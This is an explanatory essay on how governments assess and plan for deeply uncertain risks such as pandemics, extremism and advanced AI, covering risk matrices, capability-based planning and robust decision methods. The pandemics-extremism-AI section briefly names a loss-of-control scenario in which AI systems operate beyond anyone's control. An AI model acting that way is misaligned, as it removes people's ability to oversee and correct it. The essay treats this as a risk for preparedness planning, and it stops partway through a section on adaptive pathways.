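# National risk assessment under deep uncertainty, from pandemics and extremism to advanced AI

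## What a national risk assessment is, and what makes a risk deeply uncertain

A national risk assessment is a government's periodic comparison of the most serious risks to the country. Officials estimate how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, using the same scales for events as different as a river flood, a power grid failure, a pandemic and a bomb on a train. Ministers can then use the results to decide which risks to prepare for, since no budget covers them all.

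National risk assessment took shape in the early 2000s, as European states widened their idea of security from military defence to the protection of civilians, according to Lidén's essay *National Risk Assessments* (Peace Research Institute Oslo, 2021). Britain and the Netherlands introduced the pioneering public versions in 2007 and 2008. The European Union asked all its member states for an assessment in 2010, and since 2015 they have had to submit a summary every three years. In 2018 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich states, published a comparison of twenty countries, also titled *National Risk Assessments*. Most European assessments leave out military risks, partly because the military's own assessments are secret.

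Specialists in ministries and agencies carry out national risk assessments with help from outside experts, but arrangements differ considerably between countries. In Britain each risk has an owner, usually a government department, and the owner estimates its likelihood and impact, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains. The full British assessment is internal, and the National Risk Register is its public version. Ireland splits the job between the prime minister's department and the Department of Defence, and updates its assessment every year. Israel's National Emergency Management Authority gives all ministries common reference scenarios to plan against. In the United States agencies assess risks separately, each on its own schedule. The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* links this to the size and specialisation of the American government.

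Governments use the results to set national strategy. The British National Security Strategy has been based on a national assessment since 2010, and the Dutch government requested its 2019 assessment to inform a new security strategy. Departments, councils and companies use the public versions to write emergency plans. Sometimes the most useful result is the discovery that nobody is managing a risk. The Tony Blair Institute's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2025) describes an Eastern European country whose first assessment found risks that no department was managing, after which its leaders assigned responsibility for them. The institute advises governments on such assessments, so its enthusiasm warrants some caution. However, the OECD's own case studies also found that governments struggle to act on the risks they identify. One American official told its researchers, "Leadership may be reluctant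 to take on additional responsibilities without corresponding resources."

### How assessors score a risk

Britain's vocabulary is the easiest to pin down because the country publishes its scales. The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* calls an accident or natural event a hazard and a malicious attack a threat. Officials now also use the term "malicious risks" for those that arise from someone's intention to do harm. A large danger can still pose a small risk. Lidén gives the examples of earthquakes and foreign attack, where the risk may be low if the country is hard to hurt and well able to cope.

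Assessors score specific scenarios because a broad category such as "flooding" cannot be scored directly. A scenario describes a course of events, including its cause, context and consequences, for use in scoring or planning rather than as a prediction. For river flooding, the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) assumes an event that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and knocks out electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. This is a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of the risk that assessors judge plausible. Britain requires one for every risk so that risks can be compared. A methodology document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released explains that otherwise the assessment might compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

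The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood as the chance that the scenario occurs at least once within a set period. For a flood scenario, this is narrower than the chance of any flood anywhere. Impact is the scale of the harm. The British impact scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. A risk matrix is a grid that places each risk by its likelihood class and impact class. The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

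In an invented example, one scenario has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years and would kill 2,000 people, while another has a 0.5% chance and would kill 40,000. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives the expected impact, which is 200 deaths in both cases. A minister who considered only that figure would treat the two scenarios as equal. The matrix plots them separately, which is sensible because 40,000 deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals that would cope with 2,000.

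Now suppose the true figure is not known to be 0.5% but could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%. Expected deaths then range from 20 to 2,000. The second scenario could be anywhere from a tenth as bad as the first to ten times as bad, so assessors can no longer tell which should rank higher.

A rough estimate is often enough to put a risk in the right British likelihood class. The classes are below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and above 25%, so each of the middle three spans a factor of five. The time periods are more likely to mislead, because assessors look five years ahead for non-malicious risks but only two for malicious ones. An event with a steady 2% chance each year has about a 10% chance of happening over five years and about a 4% chance over two, so assessors would place it one class lower if it were malicious.

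Governments also disagree with one another. *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, from the Swiss research centre CSS, compared the scores that nine European countries and the reinsurer Swiss Re gave to five dangers, including pandemics and severe space weather. It found noteworthy differences in both likelihood and impact, even though the countries' exposure to these dangers is correlated. Different scenarios may account for part of the spread, but are unlikely to account for all of it. The finding lends some support to the complaint, made by Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty in 2012 and repeated by Lidén, that governments present these assessments as objective and gloss over the political choices and thin evidence in them.

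### When the odds are missing

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) explained why some probabilities deserve more trust than others by distinguishing three ways of arriving at them. We can calculate the chance of throwing a six without rolling the die. To find the chance that a given building will burn, an insurer has to count how often similar buildings have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither and has only an estimate, because his situation is "so entirely unique" that there are too few similar cases to count. Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where the probability can be measured and called the rest "uncertainty". Government assessors call both "risk", which hides the difference.

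Knight's view was less absolute than people sometimes suggest. He thought the difference between counting and estimating was a matter of degree, since anyone who interprets similarity loosely enough can find comparable cases. He also observed that the manufacturer will form a probability anyway and act on it.

Deep uncertainty is a broader condition. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, defined it as a state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

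- the models that describe how the main driving forces relate to each other
- the probabilities of the key variables in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes

Knight's manufacturer knows how a factory makes money and that he wants a profit, so he lacks only the second item in the RAND definition, the probabilities. The definition covers disagreement as well as ignorance, so a question can be deeply uncertain even when everyone involved feels sure of their own answer.

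Standard decision analysis roughly amounts to averaging over experts' best guesses. It lists the outcomes of each option, weights them by likelihood and picks the option with the best average. Lempert and colleagues grant that this is the only logically consistent procedure when its assumptions hold, but they think the assumptions fail for long-term policy. Nobody can know the likelihood of a technological or political upheaval that could matter more than everything else. Experts also consistently underestimate how often they will be surprised, so questioning them more carefully does not solve the problem. On a contested issue such as climate change, each side will pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted.

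Defenders of averaging can reply that every choice implies some odds, whether or not anyone writes them down, and Knight's manufacturer supports their case. They disagree with their critics about whether a weakly grounded number does more to make a decision rigorous or to mislead the people making it. RAND's approach, called robust decision making, is to look for options that do reasonably well across a very wide range of futures, rather than the best option under one set of odds.

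That argument concerned policies with effects over decades, but a national risk assessment covers the next two to five years. The chance of a severe storm over five years is not deeply uncertain, so assessors have to decide for each risk whether the term applies.

### Scores, scenarios and response capabilities

Governments have three broad approaches to work with, and each answers a different question.

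Multi-criteria analysis is a way to judge which risks are worst when their harms differ in kind. Assessors score each risk on several criteria, such as deaths, cost and environmental damage, and combine the scores using stated weights or rules. The Dutch government built its assessment this way from 2007. The weights are value judgements, and writing them down at least shows people what they disagree about. Assessors can score a risk's harm without knowing its probability, but they usually need the probability to rank risks overall.

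Planners use scenarios to explore what could happen and whether existing plans would cope. In the usual form, as Lempert and colleagues at RAND describe it, a group starts from a decision it has to make, lists the forces that could affect it, picks the most important and uncertain ones, and writes three or four different stories about the future. Some members may think a story very unlikely, but none should be able to prove it impossible. In a famous success, managers at the oil company Shell reacted quickly when oil prices collapsed in the early 1980s because they had already thought through a scenario in which that happened. But the RAND team argued that any small set of stories is arbitrary and will leave out futures that matter, and that the method offers no systematic way to compare policies. People also prefer stories about one dramatic event, so slow deterioration tends to get less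 attention than it should.

Capability-based planning focuses on what the country must be able to do. A response capability is something a government can do in a crisis, with the people, powers, equipment and plans it takes. (What an AI system can do is called a model capability.) Planners take a wide range of scenarios, identify the tasks that recur across them, and work out which response capabilities the government needs. The British government already plans partly this way. It says it prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, and keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for use whatever the cause. This approach can help with a disaster that nobody listed, but only if its consequences are familiar. Planners also still have to consider likelihood when they decide how large a stockpile should be.

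A government can run all three in one cycle. Scenario writers describe the events, assessors score them, and planners work out which capabilities the government needs to respond to the whole set. Exercises then show where those capabilities fall short before the next cycle begins.

### Pandemics, extremism and advanced AI

These three risks strain that cycle in very different ways. Pandemics strain it least, because they recur and because a virus does not deliberately exploit gaps in a plan. The world has had influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and then Covid-19. A crude count gives roughly a one-in-five chance of another pandemic within any five years, and about a 9% chance of one on the scale of the two worst, 1918 and Covid-19. Both figures fall within the 5 to 25% class that the UK Government assigns to its 2026 scenario, in which up to half the population develops symptoms.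 However, the 9% estimate rests on only two events, and the next pathogen may behave like neither.

Extremists can adapt to countermeasures. If police protect one kind of target, attackers may choose another, so the likelihood of an attack depends partly on what the government does about it. Last decade's attack frequencies therefore reflect tactics and defences that have since changed. British officials shortened the assessment period for malicious risks to two years because such threats can change much more quickly than others. Experts also disagree about what drives terrorism, and Lidén lists religion, mental health, poverty, racism and the internet among the rival explanations. They thus disagree about the model as well as the odds, though assessors at least have many past attacks to study.

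Catastrophic failures of advanced AI have no frequency record. The possible scenarios include an attacker using AI to cause mass casualties, and a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is difficult or impossible. Neither has happened on a catastrophic scale, so an assessor must rely on some loosely similar class of events and has wide discretion in choosing it. The technology also changes within one assessment cycle. The British register of 2023 drew on an internal assessment that officials completed in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year. Private firms that build the systems also hold much of the evidence, including test results and records of near misses, so a government depends on what they choose or are obliged to share.

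Britain has so far put AI partly outside the matrix. It treats AI's evolving impact as a chronic risk, a long-running challenge that wears down security or welfare, rather than an acute risk, which is a discrete emergency. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks by a separate method, and the owners of acute risks must also show how AI could make those risks worse. This arrangement suits slow harms and AI-assisted versions of familiar attacks. It suits a sudden loss of control over AI less well, because that would be an acute emergency arising from a chronic risk.

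When nobody can credibly estimate likelihood, impact scores and lists of response capabilities seem safer to use than the risk matrix, since neither has to start from a probability. But a finance ministry still has to decide how to divide one budget among vaccines, armed police and AI specialists.

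## Capability-based planning in defence and homeland security, from 2001

Capability-based planning entered government through the military. For decades, American officials had sized their forces to fight one or two hypothetical wars. In 2001, the Pentagon's main strategy review adopted capability-based planning instead. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), the RAND analyst Paul K. Davis set out how the Secretary of Defense could do this. He insisted that planners work within a budget that forces them to choose. Civilian officials borrowed the method a few years later but largely left out the budget.

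### Why one big enemy stopped being enough

From the early 1960s, when Robert McNamara ran the Pentagon, planners worked from a "bounding threat", an enemy so formidable that a force able to fight it could presumably handle anything smaller. Davis calls this a trick that worked reasonably well while the Soviet Union existed. The Soviets could threaten the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so a force built to fight them had to be versatile. In 1993, with the Soviet Union gone, Defense Secretary Les Aspin substituted two regional wars, one against Iraq and one against North Korea. Planners then assumed that both countries had larger armies than they were likely to have.

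Each of these was a point scenario, meaning that it fixed the enemy, the warning time, the dates and the forces on each side. A point scenario tests only some of the abilities a force needs, and it can make the rest too easy. An enemy needs time to assemble a huge army, so a planner who assumes a huge army also assumes plenty of warning. A war in a familiar place comes with bases that already hold supplies. Davis found it ironic that people accused the Pentagon of worst-case planning when its scenarios were so optimistic in these respects. A national risk assessment that uses one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk can have the same problem, since the version that kills the most people may not be the one that arrives with the least warning.

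Davis thought it was confusing to describe the change as a move from threats to capabilities, as people often do, because nobody would seriously propose spending nearly $400 billion a year on defence against no enemy in particular. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) agrees that the problem with earlier planning was more its use of point scenarios than its study of threats.

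### Testing options across a space of scenarios

Davis's method starts with a long list of "name-level" scenarios, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan or an American intervention in the "next Kosovo". He lists fifteen. He thought such a list was useful mainly for broadening the imagination, because a name leaves out nearly everything that decides who wins. An attack after a month's warning, with strong allies helping, calls for different forces from a surprise attack with no allies.

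Planners therefore take each name and work out what they would have to specify to run a war game about it. Davis groups these inputs into six categories:

- the political and military context, including allies and warning time
- each side's objectives and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how well those forces fight, given their training and morale
- terrain and weather
- other assumptions in the model, such as how fast an army can move

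Varying the inputs produces a space of scenarios. Planners also have to decide what counts as success, since stopping an army early takes different forces from stopping it eventually. The cases can run into the millions, so analysts explore them using a simple model with few variables. They then use detailed simulations and human war games to check that they haven't left anything important out of the simple model.

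One of Davis's examples is the task of stopping an invading army from the air within 100 kilometres, roughly the depth of Kuwait. He and two colleagues varied five things:

- the army's speed (35 or 70 kilometres a day)
- the number of armoured vehicles it can lose before it halts (1,000 or 3,000)
- the time for which its air defences keep attackers away (one or five days)
- the number of vehicles each attacking aircraft destroys per day (4 or 8)
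- the number of aircraft, or their equivalent in missiles, available at the start (100 or 200)

Combining these values gives 32 cases, and the defenders meet the goal only when several conditions are favourable at once. If the air defences hold for five days, the slower army covers 175 kilometres before the first attack, and the faster one covers 350. Buying more aircraft cannot shorten that advance. Spending the money on defeating the air defences would help more, and Davis deliberately left the method open. Stealth aircraft, long-range missiles or attacks on the defences themselves might all work.

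This kind of analysis shows where an option would probably succeed or fail, and where the result depends on something else. Davis judged a proposed rapid strike force more by how many additional situations it would allow American troops to handle than by how much better they would do in the standard war.

### Choosing within a budget

The last step is to choose what to buy. Davis illustrated it with a multi-criteria scorecard that used invented numbers. Planners rate each possible purchase out of ten for its value in two kinds of war, for managing the forces, and for reassuring allies and deterring enemies. The existing force scores 5 on every criterion. Planners then compare each purchase's weighted total with its cost.

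| Possible purchase | Weighted score | Extra cost ($ billion) | Score per $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bombs | 6.2 | 0.05 | 123 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 6.8 | 0.25 | 27 |
| Support for independent brigades | 7.1 | 0.30 | 24 |
| Extra F-22 fighter squadron | 6.2 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Smaller command and surveillance package | 6.4 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Larger command and surveillance package | 7.0 | 2.00 | 4 |

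The bombs and the fighter squadron have the same score, but the squadron costs twelve times as much. The last column divides the whole score by the cost. It would make more sense to divide only the improvement over 5, but the order is the same either way. Davis recommended looking for purchases that rank high under many sets of weights.

He did not think any formula could settle how much of a capability is enough. Multiplying likelihood by harm can badly mislead defence planners, since some wars are unlikely only because the United States is ready to fight them. Cutting forces because a war looks unlikely could make it more likely. The same objection applies to terrorism where preparation deters attackers, but not to earthquakes or natural pandemics, because having fewer hospital beds does not make them more likely.

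Bennett, Davis and colleagues (2003) reported that the Defense Department had adopted capability-based planning. The department's habits changed more slowly. In 2002 Davis had noticed that officials were holding imaginative war games about new threats, while many of the big studies still used the old scenarios. When Davis began a study for the department in late 2005, it was still looking for a general framework for reviewing its capabilities.

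### Fifteen imagined disasters

The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave civilian officials a similar problem. In December 2003 President George W. Bush ordered a national policy on preparedness for terrorism, disasters and other emergencies, and the new Department of Homeland Security adopted the Pentagon's method. The *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) describes that method in nearly the same words Davis used.

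US officials wrote fifteen scenarios, from a nuclear bomb in a city to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, aiming for the smallest number that would show the range of response capabilities the country needed. Other officials then listed nearly 4,800 tasks that such events might require. The Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) groups the critical tasks under 37 capabilities and sets measures for them. For example, officials should take no more than 15 minutes to notify people of an order to stay indoors, and no more than 72 hours to complete an evacuation if they have advance warning. Some entries are very detailed. The public information entry, which planners sized using the earthquake scenario, provides for ten press officers per county and a briefing room with flags and a lectern.

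Homeland security officials left out two parts of Davis's method. They wrote one main version of each disaster where he would have explored a range of cases, although they designed the scenarios so that local planners could adapt them. They also put off the question of money. The department told the groups that suggested target levels not to let current resources limit their thinking, and said that the list did not commit the federal government to any funding.

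The nuclear scenario shows what can go wrong when a scenario has only one version. To estimate casualties, its writers assumed that nobody exposed to the fallout would take shelter or leave during the first 96 hours, because their computer model could not track people who did. Yet they also thought that decisions about when to shelter and when to leave would probably save the most lives. Because the estimate leaves out sheltering, it cannot help anyone decide how much to spend on warning the public.

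### From scenario to gap in an influenza pandemic

Scenario 3 is a natural influenza pandemic that begins in China and spreads to other countries. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) puts its toll at 87,000 deaths, 300,000 people in hospital and an economic impact of $70 billion to $160 billion.

Planners then work out what people would have to do. A pandemic would require many of the capabilities on the 2007 list, including laboratory testing, quarantine, mass distribution of preventive drugs, and "medical surge", which means treating far more patients than usual. One task for ambulance services, for example, is to ensure that crews and their families have vaccines, preventive drugs and protective equipment. A matching measure is whether there is a plan to get drugs and equipment to front-line staff within 24 hours of an outbreak. Another measure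 for ambulance services is whether cities of more than 300,000 people keep one spare, fully stocked ambulance for every 100,000 residents.

The gap is the difference between the target and what a city has. If a city of 600,000 people should have six spare ambulances but has four, its gap is two, and the mayor can easily find out what two ambulances cost. The 24-hour plan is harder to judge because a city can only answer yes or no, and one that had never tested its plan could still answer yes. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) similarly notes that state plans are of little use unless states can carry them out. It was also not always clear what states should do, because scientists were uncertain about how influenza spreads and the country had no consensus on how to ration care fairly.

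Drug stocks are easier to check. In 2008 GAO, Congress's audit office, published the government's goals for its pandemic stockpile and the number of antiviral treatment courses it held.

A pandemic also undermines an assumption behind the targets. The Department of Homeland Security expected places to borrow much of what they lacked, and many of its figures describe resources to assemble when needed. That makes sense for an earthquake, but in a pandemic neighbouring places need their own ambulances.

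The bigger problem was that the scenario was too mild. A critic writing in Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, complained that 87,000 deaths was not much worse than a bad flu season, and that experts had estimated millions. Covid-19 went on to kill more than a million Americans. An error in the scenario carries through to every target derived from it, so a hospital target based on 300,000 admissions would be far too low in a pandemic ten times as severe.

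The CDC's *HHS Pandemic Planning Scenarios* takes an approach closer to Davis's. It places several influenza scenarios on a grid of severity (1 to 7) and transmissibility (1 to 5). Planners can use a grid like this to find the point at which hospitals would run out of beds, without first agreeing on which pandemic to expect.

### The bias in a fixed set

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a similar capability list for AI, counts 12 of the 15 scenarios in the *National Planning Scenarios* as terrorism and argues that this skewed the American list. The contents page of the *Scenarios* supports this count. Only the pandemic, the earthquake and the hurricane are natural events. The other 12 are attacks, including some disasters that could easily happen by accident, such as food contamination and a chlorine tank explosion.

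The Department of Homeland Security deliberately included more terrorism scenarios because the country had less experience of terrorism than of natural disasters. This is reasonable only if officials use the scenarios to supplement their experience, since those who have dealt with many hurricanes need less help imagining the next one. However, the department used the same fifteen scenarios to define what the whole country should be ready for.

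The bias probably affected the capability list less than the count suggests. Judging by their titles, about seven of the 37 capabilities deal mainly with attacks, including counter-terrorism investigation and bomb disposal. Most of the others, such as evacuation, shelter and emergency treatment, are useful after almost any disaster. The bias may have mattered more for exercises, which also used the fifteen scenarios, and for decisions about how much of each capability to hold.

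Having twelve attack scenarios did not guarantee good plans for attacks, either. Two of them involved anthrax and plague, but the Center for Health Security (2022) reviewed federal response plans, many of them about influenza, and found none that explained how to respond to a deliberate outbreak. It also found no public plan for developing drugs and vaccines against a new pathogen.

Any fixed set of scenarios omits some hazards and becomes outdated. The *National Planning Scenarios* left out nuclear power accidents, partly because regulators already required plans for those, and the set was expected to need revision over time. Mengesha and colleagues argue that it continued to shape American planning long after the threats had changed. However, they mistakenly treat the 2007 capability list as still in use, when the government replaced it after 2011. The scenarios have stayed in use longer,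 and Prepare Iowa, a state training site, offers them for drills and exercises on its *National Planning Scenarios* page.

### Core capabilities and local targets

In March 2011 President Barack Obama issued a preparedness directive (PPD-8). According to the PPD-8 Implementation Team's *Strategic National-level Risk Assessment (SNRA)*, the directive's implementation plan required the homeland security secretary to carry out a national risk assessment that would show where the country needed "core capabilities". Officials also had to set performance objectives for those capabilities. They named 31 core capabilities that September and raised the number to 32 in 2015.

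The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also gave local governments more say over which scenarios to plan for. In a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA), a state or large urban area picks the threats that concern it most, describes how each would affect it, and sets targets for its core capabilities. It then reports each year how close it is to those targets and whether any shortfall is in planning, organisation, equipment, training or exercises. In its 2018 guidance, FEMA asks for a new THIRA every three years. For a pandemic, a state might set a target of treating 2,000 patients within 72 hours. If it could treat only 1,400, it would report a gap of 600.

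A skewed national list can do less damage when there are many local lists, but a state may overlook a danger it has never faced. The Netherlands and Britain have since developed their own capability assessments, which they run nationally.

Auditors have questioned the American scores because jurisdictions grade themselves. A state that wants a grant has a reason to report large gaps, while a governor facing re-election may prefer to report small ones. FEMA's main response was its 2018 guidance, which standardized the wording of targets and left blanks for the number of people and the time. FEMA can now compare and add up the results more easily, but jurisdictions still supply the numbers themselves.

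In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a National Risk Register that would quantify natural and malicious risks to the country's infrastructure and guide federal budgets and state and private investment. Officials had 240 days, until mid-November 2025, to produce it. In the same order, he told them to move preparedness policy away from the all-hazards approach, in which governments build capabilities for use in any disaster.

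In late 2026 federal policy is therefore moving back towards ranking risks, which is closer to British practice. Davis's objection about deterrence applies to any budget that officials set this way.

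## Decision methods for deep uncertainty, from 2003

A government with a good set of scenarios still has to choose what to buy, and the best purchase for one scenario may be poor for another. If officials trust their probabilities, they can choose the option with the best average outcome. If they don't, they need another decision rule, or stated way of choosing among options. Economists and statisticians had proposed several by the end of the 1950s. From 2003, researchers at RAND and later in the Netherlands built planning methods on these rules, extending the kind of exploration Davis had proposed for defence.

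### Four rules and one budget

Suppose a government can afford one of three preparations for the next five years. A stockpile of antiviral drugs would work well against influenza and badly against anything else. A vaccine factory would need months to produce its first doses, but it could make vaccines against new pathogens. A reserve of hospital beds and trained staff would help somewhat in any health emergency. The table gives invented figures, in £ billion, for the total loss, including the cost of the preparation.

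| Option | No emergency | Influenza pandemic | New virus | Deliberate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug stockpile | 2 | 40 | 200 | 150 |
| Vaccine factory | 8 | 90 | 120 | 100 |
| Hospital reserve | 5 | 60 | 150 | 125 |

Two panels of experts agree that there is an 80% chance of no emergency, but they divide the other 20% differently, and both views are reasonable. The first panel points out that four of the last five pandemics were influenza, and gives influenza 15%, a new virus 4% and a deliberate release 1%. The second thinks biotechnology and closer contact with wild animals have changed the odds, and gives influenza 3%, a new virus 12% and a deliberate release 5%.

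In the formulas below, L(a, s) is the loss from option a in scenario s, and p(s) is the probability of that scenario.

- **Expected value:** choose the option with the smallest Σ p(s) × L(a, s), which is its average loss weighted by probability.
- **Maximin:** choose the option with the smallest value of max L(a, s), its loss in its worst scenario. (The name comes from the version for gains, which maximises the minimum gain.)
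- **Minimax regret:** calculate the regret R(a, s) = L(a, s) − min L(b, s), where b runs through all the options, and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.
- **Satisficing:** set a limit t and choose the option for which L(a, s) ≤ t in the most scenarios.

If a new virus appears, for example, the stockpile leads to a loss of 200 and the factory to a loss of 120, so the regret of having bought the stockpile is 80. With a satisficing limit of £125 billion, the rules give these results:

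| Rule | Stockpile | Factory | Hospital reserve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, first panel | 17.1 | 25.7 | 20.3 | Stockpile |
| Expected loss, second panel | 34.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 | Factory |
| Maximin (largest loss) | 200 | 120 | 150 | Factory |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 80 | 50 | 30 | Hospital reserve |
| Satisficing (scenarios within the limit) | 2 | 4 | 3 | Factory |

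The last three rules need no probabilities, but they need other judgements. Satisficing depends on the limit, and at £50 billion it would favour the stockpile. Maximin depends on how officials measure the result. If they counted savings compared with no preparation, the worst case for every option would be a quiet five years in which the money was wasted. Maximin would then favour the stockpile because it is the cheapest. Expected value and regret give the same answer on either measure.

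A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option it would reject can change its choice among the others. Suppose the government considers a fourth option, a network of border quarantine sites, with losses of 15, 110, 95 and 160 in the four scenarios. The network has the highest expected loss on both panels' figures, and its largest regret is 70, so the government would not choose it under any of the rules. But its loss against a new virus is 95, lower than the factory's 120, which was previously the best in that scenario. This raises the hospital reserve's largest regret from 30 to 55, while the factory's stays at 50. Under minimax regret, the government should now buy the factory, even though the losses for the factory and the hospital reserve are the same as before.

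One defence of this is that regret is meant to be a comparison, and a new option means the government could have avoided more of the loss. Lempert and colleagues accept that judgements of robustness depend on the available alternatives. Still, an official who controls the list of options could change which serious proposal wins by adding a hopeless one. The statistician L. J. Savage, who proposed the rule, recommended it as a rule of thumb for groups that are vague about their probabilities and have an option whose largest loss is acceptably small. He also noted that it can give too much influence to unlikely disasters and that it does not take into account how many people hold each view.

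### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making uses regret more cautiously. The RAND team looked for options with small regret across a wide range of futures, then searched for the futures in which those options failed. The team tested the method on the question of how the world could keep growing richer during the twenty-first century without ruining its environment.

Analysts first frame the decision by listing the actions available, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. In the RAND study, the actions were policies to speed up "decoupling", the fall in pollution per unit of economic output. The uncertainties included economic growth and the cost of cutting pollution. The team used four measures of human welfare, which differed in whether they counted the environment and whether they counted poor countries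 as well as rich ones. It represented the relationships with Wonderland, a simple computer model that divides the world into a rich North and a poor South.

Next they run each option through many futures and calculate its regret on each measure. They can also divide the regret by the best achievable result, since falling $100 short matters more when the best option earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. They then look for the conditions in which a promising option fails, revise the option, and start again.

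The team began with policies that sped up decoupling by a fixed amount. A slight speed-up did badly in many futures on measures that included the environment or the South, and no other fixed amount did well everywhere. The team then tried a policy called No Increase, which held pollution per unit of output constant after 2010. It looked robust until a computer search, launched from 500 random starting points, found a future in which cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past. In that future, the policy destroyed the South's economy. Opponents of strict environmental rules were already warning of something similar, so the scenario deserved serious attention.

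The next version, Safety Valve, had the same target but relaxed it whenever the yearly cost went above 1% of GDP. It did well in nearly all futures. In its worst one, pollution grew unchecked and caused repeated epidemics in the South, whose leaders cared nothing about health. The team called this future perverse but noted that such things sometimes happen.

The team now had to decide whether to accept Safety Valve, which had high regret in 51 of 2,278 futures. A stricter policy with no limit on costs did best in those 51 and worse in the rest. The team calculated that a decision-maker should prefer the stricter policy only if each of the 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. If φ is that ratio, the total probability of the 51 is 51φ ÷ (2,227 + 51φ), which is about 2% when all futures are equally likely and nearly 19% when φ is ten. A minister therefore only has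 to judge whether the chance of one of those 51 futures is above or below roughly one in five.

The team then asked RAND experts to suggest surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. The experts proposed a leap in technology, a global epidemic, and a future generation that did not care about nature. The leap in technology had the clearest effect on this calculation, reducing the ratio from ten to five, which corresponds to a total probability of about 12%. Safety Valve still looked like the better choice, though the team conceded that the experts would have found something more damaging with more time.

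### Scenario discovery

A list of 51 failures is hard to discuss in a meeting. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, addressed this problem in a study of California water management. They ran a computer model many times and used statistics to find the cases that mattered most to the decision, a technique now known as scenario discovery. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, define such a scenario as a set of future states of the world in which a proposed policy misses its goals.

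This reverses the usual order of scenario planning, because analysts first find out what makes the plan fail and then write the scenario. An algorithm searches for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share, such as "the virus spreads quickly and a vaccine takes more than nine months".

Analysts judge a set of conditions by its coverage and its density. Coverage is the share of the plan's failures that occur under those conditions. Density is the plan's failure rate among futures that meet the conditions. For example, a hospital plan might fail in 100 of 1,000 simulated epidemics. If 120 of the 1,000 have a fast-spreading virus and a late vaccine, and the plan fails in 84 of those, coverage is 84% and density is 70%.

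Raising either density or coverage usually lowers the other. Tighter conditions might pick out only 40 epidemics, 38 of them failures, which raises density to 95% but cuts coverage to 38%. A description that included every epidemic would have full coverage but a density of only 10%. Analysts also want as few conditions as possible, so that a minister can remember them.

A national risk assessment could use scenario discovery to choose its scenarios. The current plan may already handle a reasonable worst-case scenario picked by judgement, whereas scenario discovery is designed to find the plan's weak points. A density of 70% means that the plan fails in 70% of the simulated futures that meet the scenario's conditions. That share depends on which futures the analysts simulated, so it is not the probability that the plan would fail if those conditions occurred.

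### The weights hidden in a scenario set

Counting scenarios without weighting them in effect gives them all the same weight. In the preparedness table, averaging the four columns favours the factory, with an average loss of 79.5 against 85 for the hospital reserve and 98 for the stockpile. But this treats an emergency as 75% likely, when both panels put it at 20%. Replacing the influenza scenario with four nearly identical versions of it would change the choice to the stockpile, whose average loss would fall to about 73, against 74 for the hospital reserve and 84 for the factory.

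Satisficing has the same problem whenever it counts scenarios. Maximin and minimax regret avoid it because duplicating a scenario doesn't change the largest loss or regret, but they are very sensitive to the most extreme scenario on the list.

The 51 failures in the RAND study also depend on how the team built its sample. It spread 5,000 combinations of assumptions evenly across ranges it had chosen, then discarded more than half because they implied implausible populations. Different ranges could have produced a different number of failures, and so a different answer to the minister's question. The team also treated all the failures as equally likely, and did the same for the successes, though Lempert and colleagues noted that analysts could use other weights within each group.

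Office politics can also shape a scenario set. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (2022), by Popper, one of the three RAND authors, warns that people can game a decision by adding redundant data and model runs until other views disappear. Popper also describes how the armed services settle the Pentagon's planning scenarios through long negotiations. Once they agree, nobody wants to reopen the deal, even to add uncertainties they left out.

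Defenders of robust decision making can answer that they use the sample to find a plan's weaknesses, not to measure how common they are, just as an engineer can test a bridge against a hundred storms without predicting that those storms will happen. This answer holds as long as analysts only say that a plan fails under certain conditions. It does not justify calling a plan "robust in 98% of futures", because that figure uses the sample to measure how common failure is.

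### Adaptive pathways and signposts

Safety Valve beat the fixed policies because it could change as costs became known. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues built plans around such changes in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). In their method, planners estimate how long each action will keep working, identify what could replace it, and work out what they must do now to keep that replacement possible.

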